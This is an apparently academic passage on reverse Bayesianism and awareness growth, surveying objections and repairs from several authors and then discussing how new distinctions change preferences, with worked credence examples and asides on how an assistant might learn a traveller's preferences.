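Becker and colleagues had to pay people to state their credences because watching them choose would not have been enough. Chambers and Hayashi based an objection to reverse Bayesianism on this in 2018. According to Chakravarty and colleagues, Chambers and Hayashi show that when someone discovers a new consequence, reverse Bayesianism makes no singular prediction about her observable choices among feasible acts. In one of Chambers and Hayashi's examples, which Becker and colleagues retell, a student choosing between two economics PhD programmes expects to end up at either a research university or a teaching college, and then realises that she might get a job in the private sector.

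Suppose she had preferred the first programme. Reverse Bayesianism is consistent with whichever she chooses now, because it fixes neither her credence in the new outcome nor its utility. She might switch to the second because she thinks it more likely to lead to a private-sector job and likes the idea, or stay with the first because she dislikes the idea or thinks such a job unlikely. The same holds for the traveller's choice between the train and the bus, so seeing only whether she switched gives no evidence about whether she is a reverse Bayesian.

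The objection about new consequences is fair, but the theory still restricts what someone may do with her old options after discovering a new act. Even for new consequences, the theory makes definite predictions about bets whose two sides pay the same in the new states. Karni and colleagues mention that one could measure revised beliefs by the odds a person would accept, and the urn experiments do roughly that.

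The problem is more serious for a learner that sees only bookings, because bookings are choices among feasible acts. An assistant that can ask questions could instead ask the traveller whether she would prefer the train or the bus if she knew the train would run but not whether it would be on time. According to the theory, she should choose the train both before and after she becomes aware of cancellation, because the train is worth 7.6 given that it runs and the bus is worth 7. If her answer changes, then either her utilities have changed or the discovery has changed how punctual she expects running trains to be.

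## Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism and the repairs offered

A traveller who follows reverse Bayesianism cannot become more pessimistic about the punctuality of the trains that do run just because she has realised that operators cancel some trains. Several philosophers have described cases in which they think a discovery can reasonably change the relative probabilities of possibilities the person already knew about. Defenders of the rule have tried to narrow it, or to redescribe the cases so that they are consistent with it.

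### The general rule

Karni and Vierø stated their rule for states. The philosophers' version covers propositions such as "the train will be late", which can be true in many states. Let *P* stand for a person's credences before a discovery and *P*⁺ for her credences afterwards. As Steele and Stefánsson formulate the rule, if *A* and *B* are incompatible basic propositions and she gave each of them some credence, then

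$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

A basic proposition is a simple claim with no "and", "or" or "not" in it. The rule would fail immediately if it were not restricted to basic propositions. When the traveller gave cancellation a credence of 0.1, the ratio of "on time" to "late" stayed at 1.5. But her credence in "not on time" rose from 0.4 to 0.46, so the ratio of "on time" to "not on time" fell from 1.5 to about 1.17. Any credence above zero in cancellation would have lowered that ratio.

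The main argument for the rule is that people should not change their beliefs more than they have reason to. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, illustrates it with a horse race. A racegoer has studied the only two entrants she knows of, Speedy and Steady, and has judged how likely each is to win. She then hears that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing. Bradley requires her to add the third horse to her list of possibilities, keep her credences consistent, and leave alone any part of her view that the news gives her no reason to revise. Hearing of another horse is no reason to favour Speedy over Steady, so the ratio of her credences in their winning should stay the same. Bradley allows an exception if the horses run differently in a larger field, because the news is then also evidence about the old entrants.

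Conditionalisation is conservative in a similar way, because learning *A* leaves a person's credences conditional on *A* unchanged. For awareness growth, Bradley replaces *A* with the claim that one of the old possibilities is true. The person's new credences conditional on that claim should match her old credences.

### When a new possibility is evidence

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is plausible for cases like the horse race, but they object that a newly discovered possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

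One of their examples comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light from a stationary one, but they had never thought of special relativity, according to which both would measure the same speed. After Einstein proposed the theory and they accepted it, they were much more confident that the measured speed did not depend on the observer's motion. This is not the cleanest case, since accepting a theory takes more than becoming aware of it.

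Their everyday example is better. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to the two simply being warm friends.

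Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that before that evening his credence was 0.1 in an affair and 0.9 in friendship, and he gave a secret visit a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair but only 0.01 if they were friends. After he sees the visit, his odds on an affair are 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.01, or about 5.6 to 1. When he hears about the possible party, he realises that friends might well meet in secret just before his birthday, and raises the 0.01 to 0.05. The odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, even though he has seen nothing new, because the visit is now weaker evidence of an affair.

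Steele and Stefánsson think awareness grows by expansion in both examples. They use a cinema example to show that refinement can also produce a counterexample. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that tonight's foreign film is a thriller and 0.5 that it is a comedy. It then occurs to her that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so she expects easy dialogue, which she associates with thrillers. If her credence in easy dialogue is 0.8, and she thinks 70% of films with easy dialogue are thrillers but only 30% of the others are, her credence in a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

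### Was it the discovery that did it?

A defender of the rule could reply that the propositions have changed. On this view, "they are having an affair" means one thing to a man who has never thought of a surprise party and another to a man who has, so no single proposition has changed in credence. Steele and Stefánsson think this is ad hoc, because from the man's own point of view he is wondering about the same affair as before. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, adds that if every discovery produced a new set of propositions, the rule would have no content, because there would be no old credences to compare with the new ones.

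Another reply is that the woman at the cinema was reasoning badly. She already knew what the owner was like, so she should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had not thought of language as one way a film can be simple. She had most of what she needed for the inference, and the discovery supplied the rest. In their book they add that if a discovery exposes a flaw in someone's old beliefs, it is hard to see why she should be conservative about them.

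Bradley defends reverse Bayesianism by splitting the change into two steps, much as Karni and colleagues considered doing for the injured athlete. The old ratios stay the same when awareness grows, and Bradley thinks a theory should separately model any later inference that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the second, so the second would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a formal account of this kind, in which a person extends her beliefs to the larger set of possibilities and then conditionalises. The whole change obeys reverse Bayesianism only if the conditionalising step is trivial. Piermont also accepts that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself.

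The two-step description is coherent, but it protects the rule by making it less useful for predicting what people will believe. If any discovery may prompt an inference, the rule guarantees the old ratios only until the person draws that inference. The woman at the cinema does so as soon as she thinks about the dialogue.

### Restricting the rule to irrelevant discoveries

Steele and Stefánsson instead propose keeping the rule only where the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between *A* and *B*, meaning that it favours neither over the other. Such a discovery may still lower the credence in both. If learning about cancellation reduces the traveller's credences in a punctual train and a late one by a tenth each, it is relevant to both but not to the comparison between them.

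Their formal definition uses *N*, the claim that at least one of the new propositions is true. A discovery is irrelevant to *A* versus *B* if *N* rules out both of them, or if

$$\frac{P^+(A \mid N)}{P^+(B \mid N)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Cancellation passes the test because a cancelled train is neither on time nor late. At the cinema, *N* is the claim that the dialogue is either easy or hard, which is certain. Conditional on *N*, thrillers and comedies have credences of 0.62 and 0.38, while their old ratio was 1, so the discovery is relevant and the rule does not apply. But because *N* is certain, the test only compares the new ratio with the old one. The restricted rule is therefore trivial for any distinction that splits every old possibility, since it requires the ratio to stay the same only when the ratio stays the same.

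### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani found a different problem with an early draft of this restriction, using two cases that look identical on paper.

In The Other Tenant, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room in a flat where his landlord also lives. The guest hears singing from the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

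The unrestricted rule fails here. The landlord and "a tenant" are incompatible and together cover every possibility, so each must keep a probability of 0.5. The landlord and Bob are also incompatible, so Bob must stay as likely as the landlord, at 0.5. The other tenant then has a probability of 0, so the guest can think of this person but must be certain that they are not the one singing.

The restricted rule does better. Another tenant being in the shower rules out both the landlord and Bob, so the discovery is irrelevant to that comparison and the guest's credences in the two stay equal. It does not rule out "a tenant", so the ratio between her credences in the landlord and "a tenant" may change. She can take *k* from each of her credences in the landlord and Bob and give 2*k* to the other tenant. With *k* = 0.1, her credences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which looks sensible.

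In The Other Tails, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker believes the tails side always shows a lion, so she assigns probability 0.5 each to the coin landing heads, landing tails and landing lion up. She then becomes aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. The restricted rule treats this case in the same way.

| The Other Tenant | The Other Tails | Credence before | Credence after, if *k* = 0.1 |
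|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Heads | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | Stonehenge | | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | Tails | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last column works for the shower but gives an absurd result for the coin. A fair coin is not more likely to land tails just because the tails side can have either of two pictures. The onlooker should keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and take the credence for Stonehenge entirely from the lion, for example by giving 0.3 to the lion and 0.2 to Stonehenge.

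The guest should preserve the ratio of credences between the landlord and Bob, while the onlooker should preserve the ratio between heads and tails. Yet their old credences and the logical relations among the propositions are the same in both cases. Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction could give the right answer for both.

In their book, Steele and Stefánsson add a second condition, Awareness Rigidity, which they apply only to the two propositions in question. If *T* is the claim that one of the old possibilities is true, then *P*⁺(*A* | *T*) must equal *P*(*A*), and likewise for *B*. The guest's credence that the singer is Bob, given that it is Bob or the landlord, is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, as before. For the onlooker with the sensible credences, the credence in the lion, given heads or the lion, is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so the condition fails and the rule no longer applies to heads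 and the lion.

The two conditions together guarantee the result. When a discovery adds new possibilities alongside the old ones,

$$P^+(A) = P^+(T)\,P^+(A \mid T) + P^+(N)\,P^+(A \mid N)$$

Awareness Rigidity makes the first term proportional to *P*(*A*), and irrelevance makes the second term either zero or proportional to *P*(*A*). The same holds for *B* with the same multipliers, so the ratio of *A*'s probability to *B*'s cannot change. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a principle whose conclusion follows so directly from its conditions is not a substantive norm. They offer it as a description of when conservatism works.

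The second condition also handles the case of the traveller who learns that her operator usually cancels very late trains. Cancellation still excludes both a punctual and a late arrival, so the discovery counts as irrelevant under the first condition alone. It fails the second because, given that the train runs, her credence in a late arrival is now lower than it was. But checking the second condition requires knowing her new credences, which the rule was supposed to help find.

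### What the guest believed before she thought of it

Mahtani's explanation is that the guest and the onlooker had attitudes to the new possibilities before thinking of them. These attitudes are dispositional, which means they show in how a person would react. For example, someone can know the answer to a quiz question and be unable to recall it, yet recognise it at once on hearing it.

To support this, Mahtani changes the story so that the guest runs the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and hears the singer shout that he and Bob are both tenants and have rights. She will be mildly surprised if this is her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if she is an old friend of both men who has often stayed in their small flat. In neither version had she thought of another tenant, so something else about her state of mind must explain the difference. Mahtani suggests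 that she had an attitude to the possibility of another tenant all along, perhaps even a credence.

If she did have a credence, ordinary conditionalisation can explain whether it changes. Something about the singer's voice might make the guest think of another tenant and also be evidence that the singer is a tenant. Seeing a Stonehenge coin would make the onlooker think of Stonehenge, but it is no evidence about how this coin will land. Mahtani admits that this does not cover cases where a possibility occurs to someone without new evidence and still changes her credences. The account is also not meant for radically new concepts.

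Bradley calls Mahtani's objection to the rule "completely sound" but rejects this explanation. Suppose he has never heard of a quetzal and would bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with *q*. He would then bet at even odds that quetzals can fly. But bets reveal a person's credences only when the person can assess what the bet is worth, so it does not follow that he already has a credence of one half in this claim, or that he should adopt one when he learns that quetzals exist.

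He also thinks that Mahtani's cases do not involve the deepest kind of unawareness. A person may have a view on something without attending to it, such as whether there is milk in her fridge. She may also be able to form a view with a little effort, such as on whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in theirs. But an ancient Egyptian lacked the concepts to form any view about which smartphone has the best battery. Dispositions are a plausible guide to a person's view in the fridge case, but no guide in the smartphone case. The traveller's discoveries are mostly closer to the fridge case, so Mahtani's account may fit her better than it fits the history of science.

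### Deciding what the old belief was about

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) tries to save the rule by adding a stage before it. A person first decides which of her new propositions corresponds to each of her old ones, then extends her credences. Bradley prefers this approach to Mahtani's and explains how it handles the two cases.

The guest has two possibilities before the discovery and three afterwards. If she matches the old possibility "Bob, the tenant" with Bob alone, the rule keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely. If she matches it with Bob and the other tenant together, the rule keeps the landlord as likely as the two tenants combined. Each choice is consistent, and the contradiction arises only when someone makes both at once. Intuitively, the guest should match the old possibility with Bob alone, while the onlooker should match "tails, with its lion"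 with tails of either design.

This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the match. Roussos proposes choosing it conservatively, by preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the discovery has not affected. He works this out for a special case and describes the proposal as partial. Bradley agrees that the approach needs a fuller account of the reasons for choosing one match over another.

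The difference between the cases seems to lie in why each person had her old credences. The onlooker gave tails 0.5 because the coin is fair, which has nothing to do with the picture. The guest gave "a tenant" 0.5 only because she could think of one tenant and one landlord. The discovery undermines the guest's reason but not the onlooker's.

### Do the arguments for conditionalising carry over?

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew tests whether six arguments for conditionalisation also settle how to respond to awareness growth. The arguments come in three pairs, each with a practical version about the results of a person's choices and another about the accuracy of her beliefs.

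One pair of arguments compares plans for revising beliefs. A person expects, by her present credences, to do best if she plans to conditionalise on whatever she learns. To calculate this, she needs each possibility she considers to specify what she would learn if it were true. These possibilities cannot specify what she would become aware of, because she would then be aware of it already. She therefore has no expected value to calculate, so these arguments permit any response to new awareness.

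Another pair requires a person's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might later have. In the practical version, the reason is that she would otherwise accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The requirement is too weak to be much use. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the left. She plans to lower it to 5/12 if she discovers the distinction between socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she discovers the distinction between social and fiscal conservatives. These two credences average to 1/2, so her plan meets the requirement even though she has no reason to follow it.

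The remaining two arguments use her old credences to judge the candidates for her new ones directly. When a discovery only subdivides old possibilities, they imply that she should leave all her old credences unchanged. When it adds a possibility, they yield no conclusion, because her old credences no longer cover everything that might be true.

Pettigrew thinks that requiring everything to stay unchanged is too strict. Suppose that someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. She then discovers that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and gives 1/4 to each of the four positions, as she would have done had she known about them from the start. Her credence that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Dividing credence equally is reasonable here only because the original thirds expressed ignorance.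 It would be unreasonable for the coin, where an equal division among the three outcomes would give heads a probability of 1/3.

Pettigrew's explanation can account for this difference. All the arguments assume that a person still accepts her old credences as a guide, and awareness growth can make her stop accepting them. Roughly, this happens when she realises that the evidence she has gathered would have led her to different credences if she had considered the new possibility from the beginning. The man who suspected an affair would have interpreted the visit differently if he had thought of a party. The guest would have spread her credence over three people, but the onlooker would still have given tails 0.5.

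People usually lose trust in only some of their old credences. Someone who hears of a new political position may reconsider what she thinks about Jan, but not her estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild. Pettigrew regards this as a description of how people respond and says that no norm determines when they should stop trusting their old credences. Two people with the same credences could therefore make the same discovery, and one could keep her ratios while the other abandoned them, without either being irrational.

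Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, formally models someone who does not fully trust her old credences. She has second-order credences about which set of credences to use, and acts on the most probable set. Suppose the traveller gives 0.99 to a set on which her train is equally likely to be punctual or late, and 0.01 to a set on which it is twice as likely to be punctual. She acts on the even odds. Then she becomes aware of noise. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to divide the old possibilities into quiet and noisy ones, so the even odds might extend in 100 different ways, each with a second-order credence of 0.0099. If the other set extends in only one way, it keeps its 0.01 and is now the most probable set. She switches to odds of 2 to 1, although she has followed reverse Bayesianism at both levels.

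Schipper points out that her initial doubt could be arbitrarily small. But the switch depends on her acting on a single set of credences. If she averaged over all of them, her credence in a punctual train would be about 0.502 before and after. The model shows that an observer could mistake a reverse Bayesian for someone who had broken the rule. It explains the tenant and the coin less well, because it does not specify which discoveries should shake a person's confidence in which comparisons. Schipper suggests that the ordinary rule suits discoveries that do not transform a person's outlook, and still expects it to be very useful in economics, for instance to work out how the best menu of contracts changes as people become aware of more.

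### Leaving room for something else

All these repairs assume that a person has no credence in a possibility until she thinks of it. The rival approach, which Karni and Vierø took in their later model, gives her a catch-all from the start for possibilities she hasn't thought of. If she has a credence of 0.2 that a wrapped book is neither a novel nor poetry, learning about short stories only divides the 0.2, and her credences in novels and poetry need not change.

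De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism already requires a catch-all. On the orthodox view, the full set of possibilities covers everything that could be true, and anyone who can entertain a proposition can entertain its denial. Someone who can think "it is a novel or poetry" can therefore think "it is neither", which is a catch-all. She needs it whether or not her awareness ever grows, and on this view every discovery is a refinement.

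The usual objection is that nobody can sensibly assign a credence to a catch-all. Scientists judge a theory by how well it fits the evidence, and they cannot do this for a theory that nobody has formulated. De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content in detail. If the friend who wrapped the book loves experimental literature, it is probably neither an ordinary novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later been rejected has reason to expect that the right one has not yet been formulated. Many ordinary propositions are no easier to assess. Someone with no training in physics may have no idea what supersymmetry says or how likely it is, but nobody concludes that she cannot have a credence in it.

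Steele and Stefánsson raise two main objections to the catch-all. First, if it means "everything I have not thought of", a person seems to need some grasp of the whole range of possibilities to know what is left over, and by assumption she cannot articulate part of that range. Second, even if she can make sense of the idea, it may be too abstract to be useful. They concede that the first objection may prove too much, since people have credences in many propositions whose meaning they could not spell out. They conclude that a person may have a catch-all but that rationality does not obviously require one, so a model should leave the question open. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, similarly concludes that a model can include a catch-all, provided that nobody assigns it a definite credence or tries to say how probable the evidence would be if it were true, but that the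 arguments for always including one fail.

De Canson's reply to the usual objection seems right for the traveller, who can judge from experience how often trips go wrong in ways she did not foresee. A catch-all would also help with Mahtani's cases. A guest who had set aside 0.2 for "someone else" and an onlooker who had set aside 0.2 for "tails with some other picture" would have started with different credences, and neither would need to change the comparison she cares about.

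A catch-all does not resolve the cinema example, because easy and hard dialogue divide films that the woman already had in mind. The reserve for unknown genres is not used, and her credence in a thriller still rises. The same is true of the suspected affair if a surprise party is just one of the things that friends might do. A catch-all can supply credence for a new possibility, but it does not determine whether that possibility is evidence about the old ones.

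### What a learner can assume

The ratio rule is a reasonable default for a learner. Romanovskiy recommends something similar for people, arguing that the rule has exceptions but can be part of a general procedure for revising credences. When the principal discovers something, the learner can keep its estimates of her old comparisons unless the discovery bears on them. Most estimates will stay the same, because a discovery about trains, for example, seldom gives her a reason to change her mind about hotels.

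It is hard to tell which discoveries give someone reason to revise her old beliefs. Suppose an assistant knows that the traveller has just learned that trains can be cancelled. If she read about cancellations in an article on strikes, she may have no reason to revise her view of how often the trains that do run are on time. If the article said that the operator cancels trains once they are badly delayed, she does have a reason. Even with a copy of the article, the assistant would not know whether her old view came from years of checking the station clock or from a guess, which would be much easier to change.

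Often only she can say whether the old ratio still holds. Pettigrew's account suggests that the assistant could ask her whether she would have judged the punctuality of running trains differently if she had known about cancellations all along. If she says no, the assistant can keep the old ratio. If she says yes, it needs a new estimate from her, because none of the repaired rules would supply one.

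## How a new distinction can change an old preference

A discovery can also change how much someone wants things she already knew about. Karni and Vierø's theorem seems to rule this out, since a person's utilities for the old consequences stay the same as her awareness grows. Karni and Vierø count this as an advantage, and they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint about the standard theory of consumers. When a new good appears, that theory replaces the old utility function with a completely new one, so we can learn nothing about someone's new preferences even from a full record of her preferences among the old goods. Their theory keeps some of that information.

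But Steele and Stefánsson point out that the consequences in Karni and Vierø's theory are maximally specific, meaning that each one describes everything about the result that matters to the person. The outcomes people compare in practice are much coarser. For example, "arriving on time" covers both quiet and noisy trips, and a traveller who has never thought about noise cannot distinguish them.

### Why coarse outcomes cause trouble

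Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty, on which Karni and Vierø's framework ultimately rests, requires specific outcomes because it assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". If she will share the drink with a friend, the outcome also has to include what the friend likes.

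She can add the weather and the friend because she has thought of them, but she cannot add a feature she is unaware of. Extra detail also creates a problem in this theory, which assumes that she can rank every way of assigning outcomes to states, even one that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

Unlike Karni and Vierø, Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets the description of outcomes become finer or coarser. In his theory, when a discovery leaves some outcomes unchanged, the gaps between their utilities keep the same relative sizes. But in general no choice of scales makes those utilities match at every level of awareness, so a person has to revise utilities as well as credences. The rule about gaps also does not cover outcomes whose description changes. Once the traveller notices noise, "arriving on time" splits into a quiet punctual trip and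 a noisy one, and the rule does not determine how much she values either.

### What a French film is worth

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 handles coarse outcomes better, because a person can assign a value to any description of how things might be. The value of a proposition *A* is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if *A* is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_i V(A \,\&\, B_i)\,P(B_i \mid A)$$

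Here, if *A* is true, exactly one of the *B*ᵢ is true. The *B*ᵢ need not be maximally specific either, because we can use the same formula to divide each of them again.

In the previous section's cinema example, a woman's belief about the film's genre changed when she noticed how hard the dialogue might be. Noticing this could also change which film she wants to see. Suppose she prefers a French film, which she values at 6, to a German one, which she values at 5. Then she realises that French dialogue can be easy or hard to follow. She values an easy French film at 8 and a hard one at 2. For simplicity, suppose that German films do not vary in this way.

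Her old value of 6 fits a two-thirds chance that the French film is easy, since 8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 6. If she now thinks the chance is only one third, the French film is worth 8 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4, and she prefers the German one.

| Chance that the French film is easy | Value of the French film | Value of the German film | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 6 | 5 | French |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
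| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | German |

Her ultimate values need not have changed. She may always have enjoyed films she could follow and disliked the others. The coarse outcome "I see a French film" was a gamble all along, and its value depended partly on the odds that she could follow the film, which she had never considered.

She did not have a credence of two thirds in easy dialogue before she thought of it, but the figure could still reflect the French films she had seen. If two thirds of them were easy, 6 would be a fair summary of how much she had enjoyed them, but a poor guide to a cinema that shows harder ones. A learner given only the 6 cannot recover the values and the probability behind it, because values of 7 and 3 with a three-quarters chance of "easy" would also average to 6.

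A learner that sees her choose the German film similarly can't tell why she chose it. She may value the French film at 4 because she expects hard dialogue, or because she now likes French films less and values both kinds at 4. This kind of ambiguity arises quite generally in Jeffrey's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single preference ordering can fit two sets of credences that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

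Telling her that tonight's French film is easy would separate the two explanations. If she was only worried about the dialogue, the French film is now worth 8 to her and she will choose it. If she has gone off French films, it is still worth 4 and she will choose the German one.

### Discovered, constructed and changed preferences

A new answer about what someone wants can come from at least three sources. A discovered preference is one she was already disposed to have. A constructed preference is one she forms while being asked. A changed preference replaces a settled earlier one. These definitions work well for simple examples but need some care in harder ones.

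If the traveller would have minded noise as soon as anyone mentioned it, then she discovers a preference for quiet when she finally notices it. But her reaction might depend on how the subject comes up. After a sleepless night in a hotel, she may hate the idea of a noisy carriage, while an advertisement for a lively bar car might have made her look forward to one. It seems reasonable to call her preference discovered only if most of the ways she might have come to notice noise would have led her to it.

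The case of the woman at the cinema is also hard to classify. She had a settled preference for the French film and now prefers the German one, so her preference seems to have changed, but she may have been disposed all along to like easy films and dislike hard ones. The answer depends on how finely one describes the options. It makes sense for a learner to apply the definitions to the most specific outcomes she can now describe. On that basis, she discovered how much the dialogue matters to her, and her choice changed because of what she expects this cinema to show.

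Constructed preferences are harder to define, because people work out many answers on the spot. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of a decision, a person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and finally chooses. If the traveller has to choose between three tickets at 14 euros each and a pass for 40, she may do the sum only when asked, but she would get the same answer however anyone asked. But if she dislikes both noise and spending money and has never weighed one against the other, her answer to how much she would pay for a quiet carriage may depend on the wording. She might say 15 euros if the question starts at 10, and 30 if it starts at 50. A preference is constructed, as the term is used here, to the extent that her answer depends on how someone asks.

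Sometimes a person cannot weigh her values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. If a learner makes her pick one, it will record a preference that she did not have.

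Acquired tastes make it hard to distinguish a changed preference from a discovered one. A person may learn to appreciate an art form more by practising it. In a sense she was always disposed to love it after years of practice, but if that were enough for a discovery, almost every change would count as one. The disposition must therefore show when she notices the new feature, without long training first. Preferences can also adapt to circumstances. If the railway withdraws the night train, the traveller may stop wanting to take it without having learned anything new about night trains.

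The film calculation explains a new choice by new beliefs and fixed ultimate values, which would not fit such cases. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) models preference change the way Jeffrey models belief change, and does not treat new preferences as following mechanically from a person's intrinsic desires. This leaves room for a change of taste that does not start with a change of belief.

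### What would tell them apart

Suppose the traveller starts paying extra for a quiet carriage. An assistant could ask her whether she would have paid for one last year if she had thought of it. If she says yes, that suggests a discovery. If she says that noise did not bother her then, that suggests a change. The assistant could also ask about the price again a week later, starting from a different figure. If her new answer is very different, the first one was probably constructed.

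None of these tests is conclusive. She may misremember how she felt last year, or work out her answer about the past on the spot too. A consistent answer also doesn't prove that she had the preference before the first question. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, people can store the results of earlier evaluations and act on them out of habit, so she may be repeating what she said last time. Asking many similar travellers who haven't been asked before, and varying the wording between them, would avoid this problem. It would show how much the wording matters on average, but not how much it mattered to her.

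The answer affects what the learner should do with its old data. If she has discovered that she minds noise, the learner should reinterpret that data. Her old bookings are still evidence about how she traded money against time, provided that noise did not vary with either. But the learner should not treat them as evidence that she was indifferent to noise, and it should apply the weight it now gives noise to last year's trips as well.

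If she constructed the answer, the learner should treat it as partly a product of the question. It could store the question's wording with the answer and keep a wide range of possible weights until she has answered the question in other forms or made some real choices. It should not let one figure she came up with when asked override a year of bookings.

If her preference has changed, the old record was accurate for its time, and someone has to decide which period's preference counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider using what a person would want if she were better informed. They think this helps when she has learned something, but not when her values have changed for some other reason. Averaging over her life would require weights for her past, present and future selves, and relying on her current preferences could give a system an incentive to change them. Her current preference is probably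 good enough for choosing next week's train, because she will take the trip soon. It is less clearly the right standard for a decision she will live with for twenty years.

### Choosing what one cannot yet imagine

The philosopher Laurie Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it. Having a child is one such experience. A childless person cannot learn what parenthood is like from descriptions, just as someone who has only ever lived in a black-and-white room cannot learn from them what it is like to see colour. Paul argues that if this knowledge matters to a decision, the person cannot choose rationally in the usual way, because they do not know how much they would value the outcome. The problem is worse if the experience would also change their preferences.

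In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) agree that such experiences can be radical but deny that they make rational choice impossible. They treat these experiences as awareness growth, because a prospective parent may not know what the possible experiences are. She might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well, which would be an expansion. Or she might realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company, which would be a refinement.

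In their model, she lists the possibilities she can describe and adds a catch-all for the rest. She could consistently prefer parenthood under every possibility on her list and still prefer to remain childless overall, if she thought parenthood much worse than childlessness under the catch-all and the catch-all likely enough to matter.

To value an outcome she cannot describe, she should ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would judge it. She may not know the answer, but she can consider several possible ones. Let *f*(*E*) be the outcome of option *f* if *E* is true, where *E* may be the catch-all, and let each *v*ᵢ⁺ be a set of values she might have after her awareness grows. Under certain conditions, her present value *v* should then be the average of the later ones:

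$$v(f(E)) = \sum_i P(v_i^+)\,v_i^+(f(E))$$

For example, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her more aware self would value the unknown part of parenthood at 10, a 30% chance of 2 and a 20% chance of −5. She should value it now at 5 + 0.6 − 1 = 4.6. This calculation applies only under fairly strict conditions. She must be sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change. She must also expect her credences in the possibilities to stay the same, and not care which later set of values she ends up with.

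The woman at the cinema can follow this principle and still be certain that she will change her mind. Suppose she values a French film at 6 and expects that learning more will either raise this to 8 or lower it to 4, with equal probability. The average of these is still 6, so she has no reason to revise her value yet.

However, she should not expect her preference to reverse in a particular direction. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who prefers going to the beach but predicts that she would rather stay home if she became aware of a kind of weather she has not thought of. By her present preferences, she should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying home, but paying to act on less information seems irrational. By contrast, they think a father of toddlers could rationally have a vasectomy to stop himself giving in to a later wish for another child. He remembers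 the sleepless nights more vividly now than he will then, so his later self is not simply better informed.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person can have credences about how she would value something she cannot describe, because she can learn from similar people who have had the experience and from her own earlier decisions. If her past career changes brought some moderately good surprises and some moderately bad ones, she can expect something similar from the next. Karni and Vierø (2016) instead give the unknown a utility of its own. Steele and Stefánsson interpret such a utility as a general attitude to the unknown, and regard relying on it as a last resort because it does not depend on what the surprise might be.

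Steele and Stefánsson's proposal is a reasonable way to plan for an unfamiliar experience, but it relies on the difference between discovering something valuable and acquiring different values. If most parents say they are glad to have had children, they may have discovered something that a childless person would also have valued, or parenthood may have changed their values. Steele and Stefánsson advise deferring only to more enlightened future selves, and they accept that this principle may rarely apply. Their advice answers Paul when the main obstacle is not knowing what the experience is like, but if the experience also changes what a person cares about, she still has to decide whether to trust her present or her future self.

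### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the difficulty of such cases as a reason to stop treating preferences as the goal. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, without the reason for the ranking. People derive their preferences from values such as health, honesty or beauty, and the preferences they form depend on the context, other people and when they are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should follow standards suited to its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, and would help her with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer. It would also let her values develop without manipulating them.

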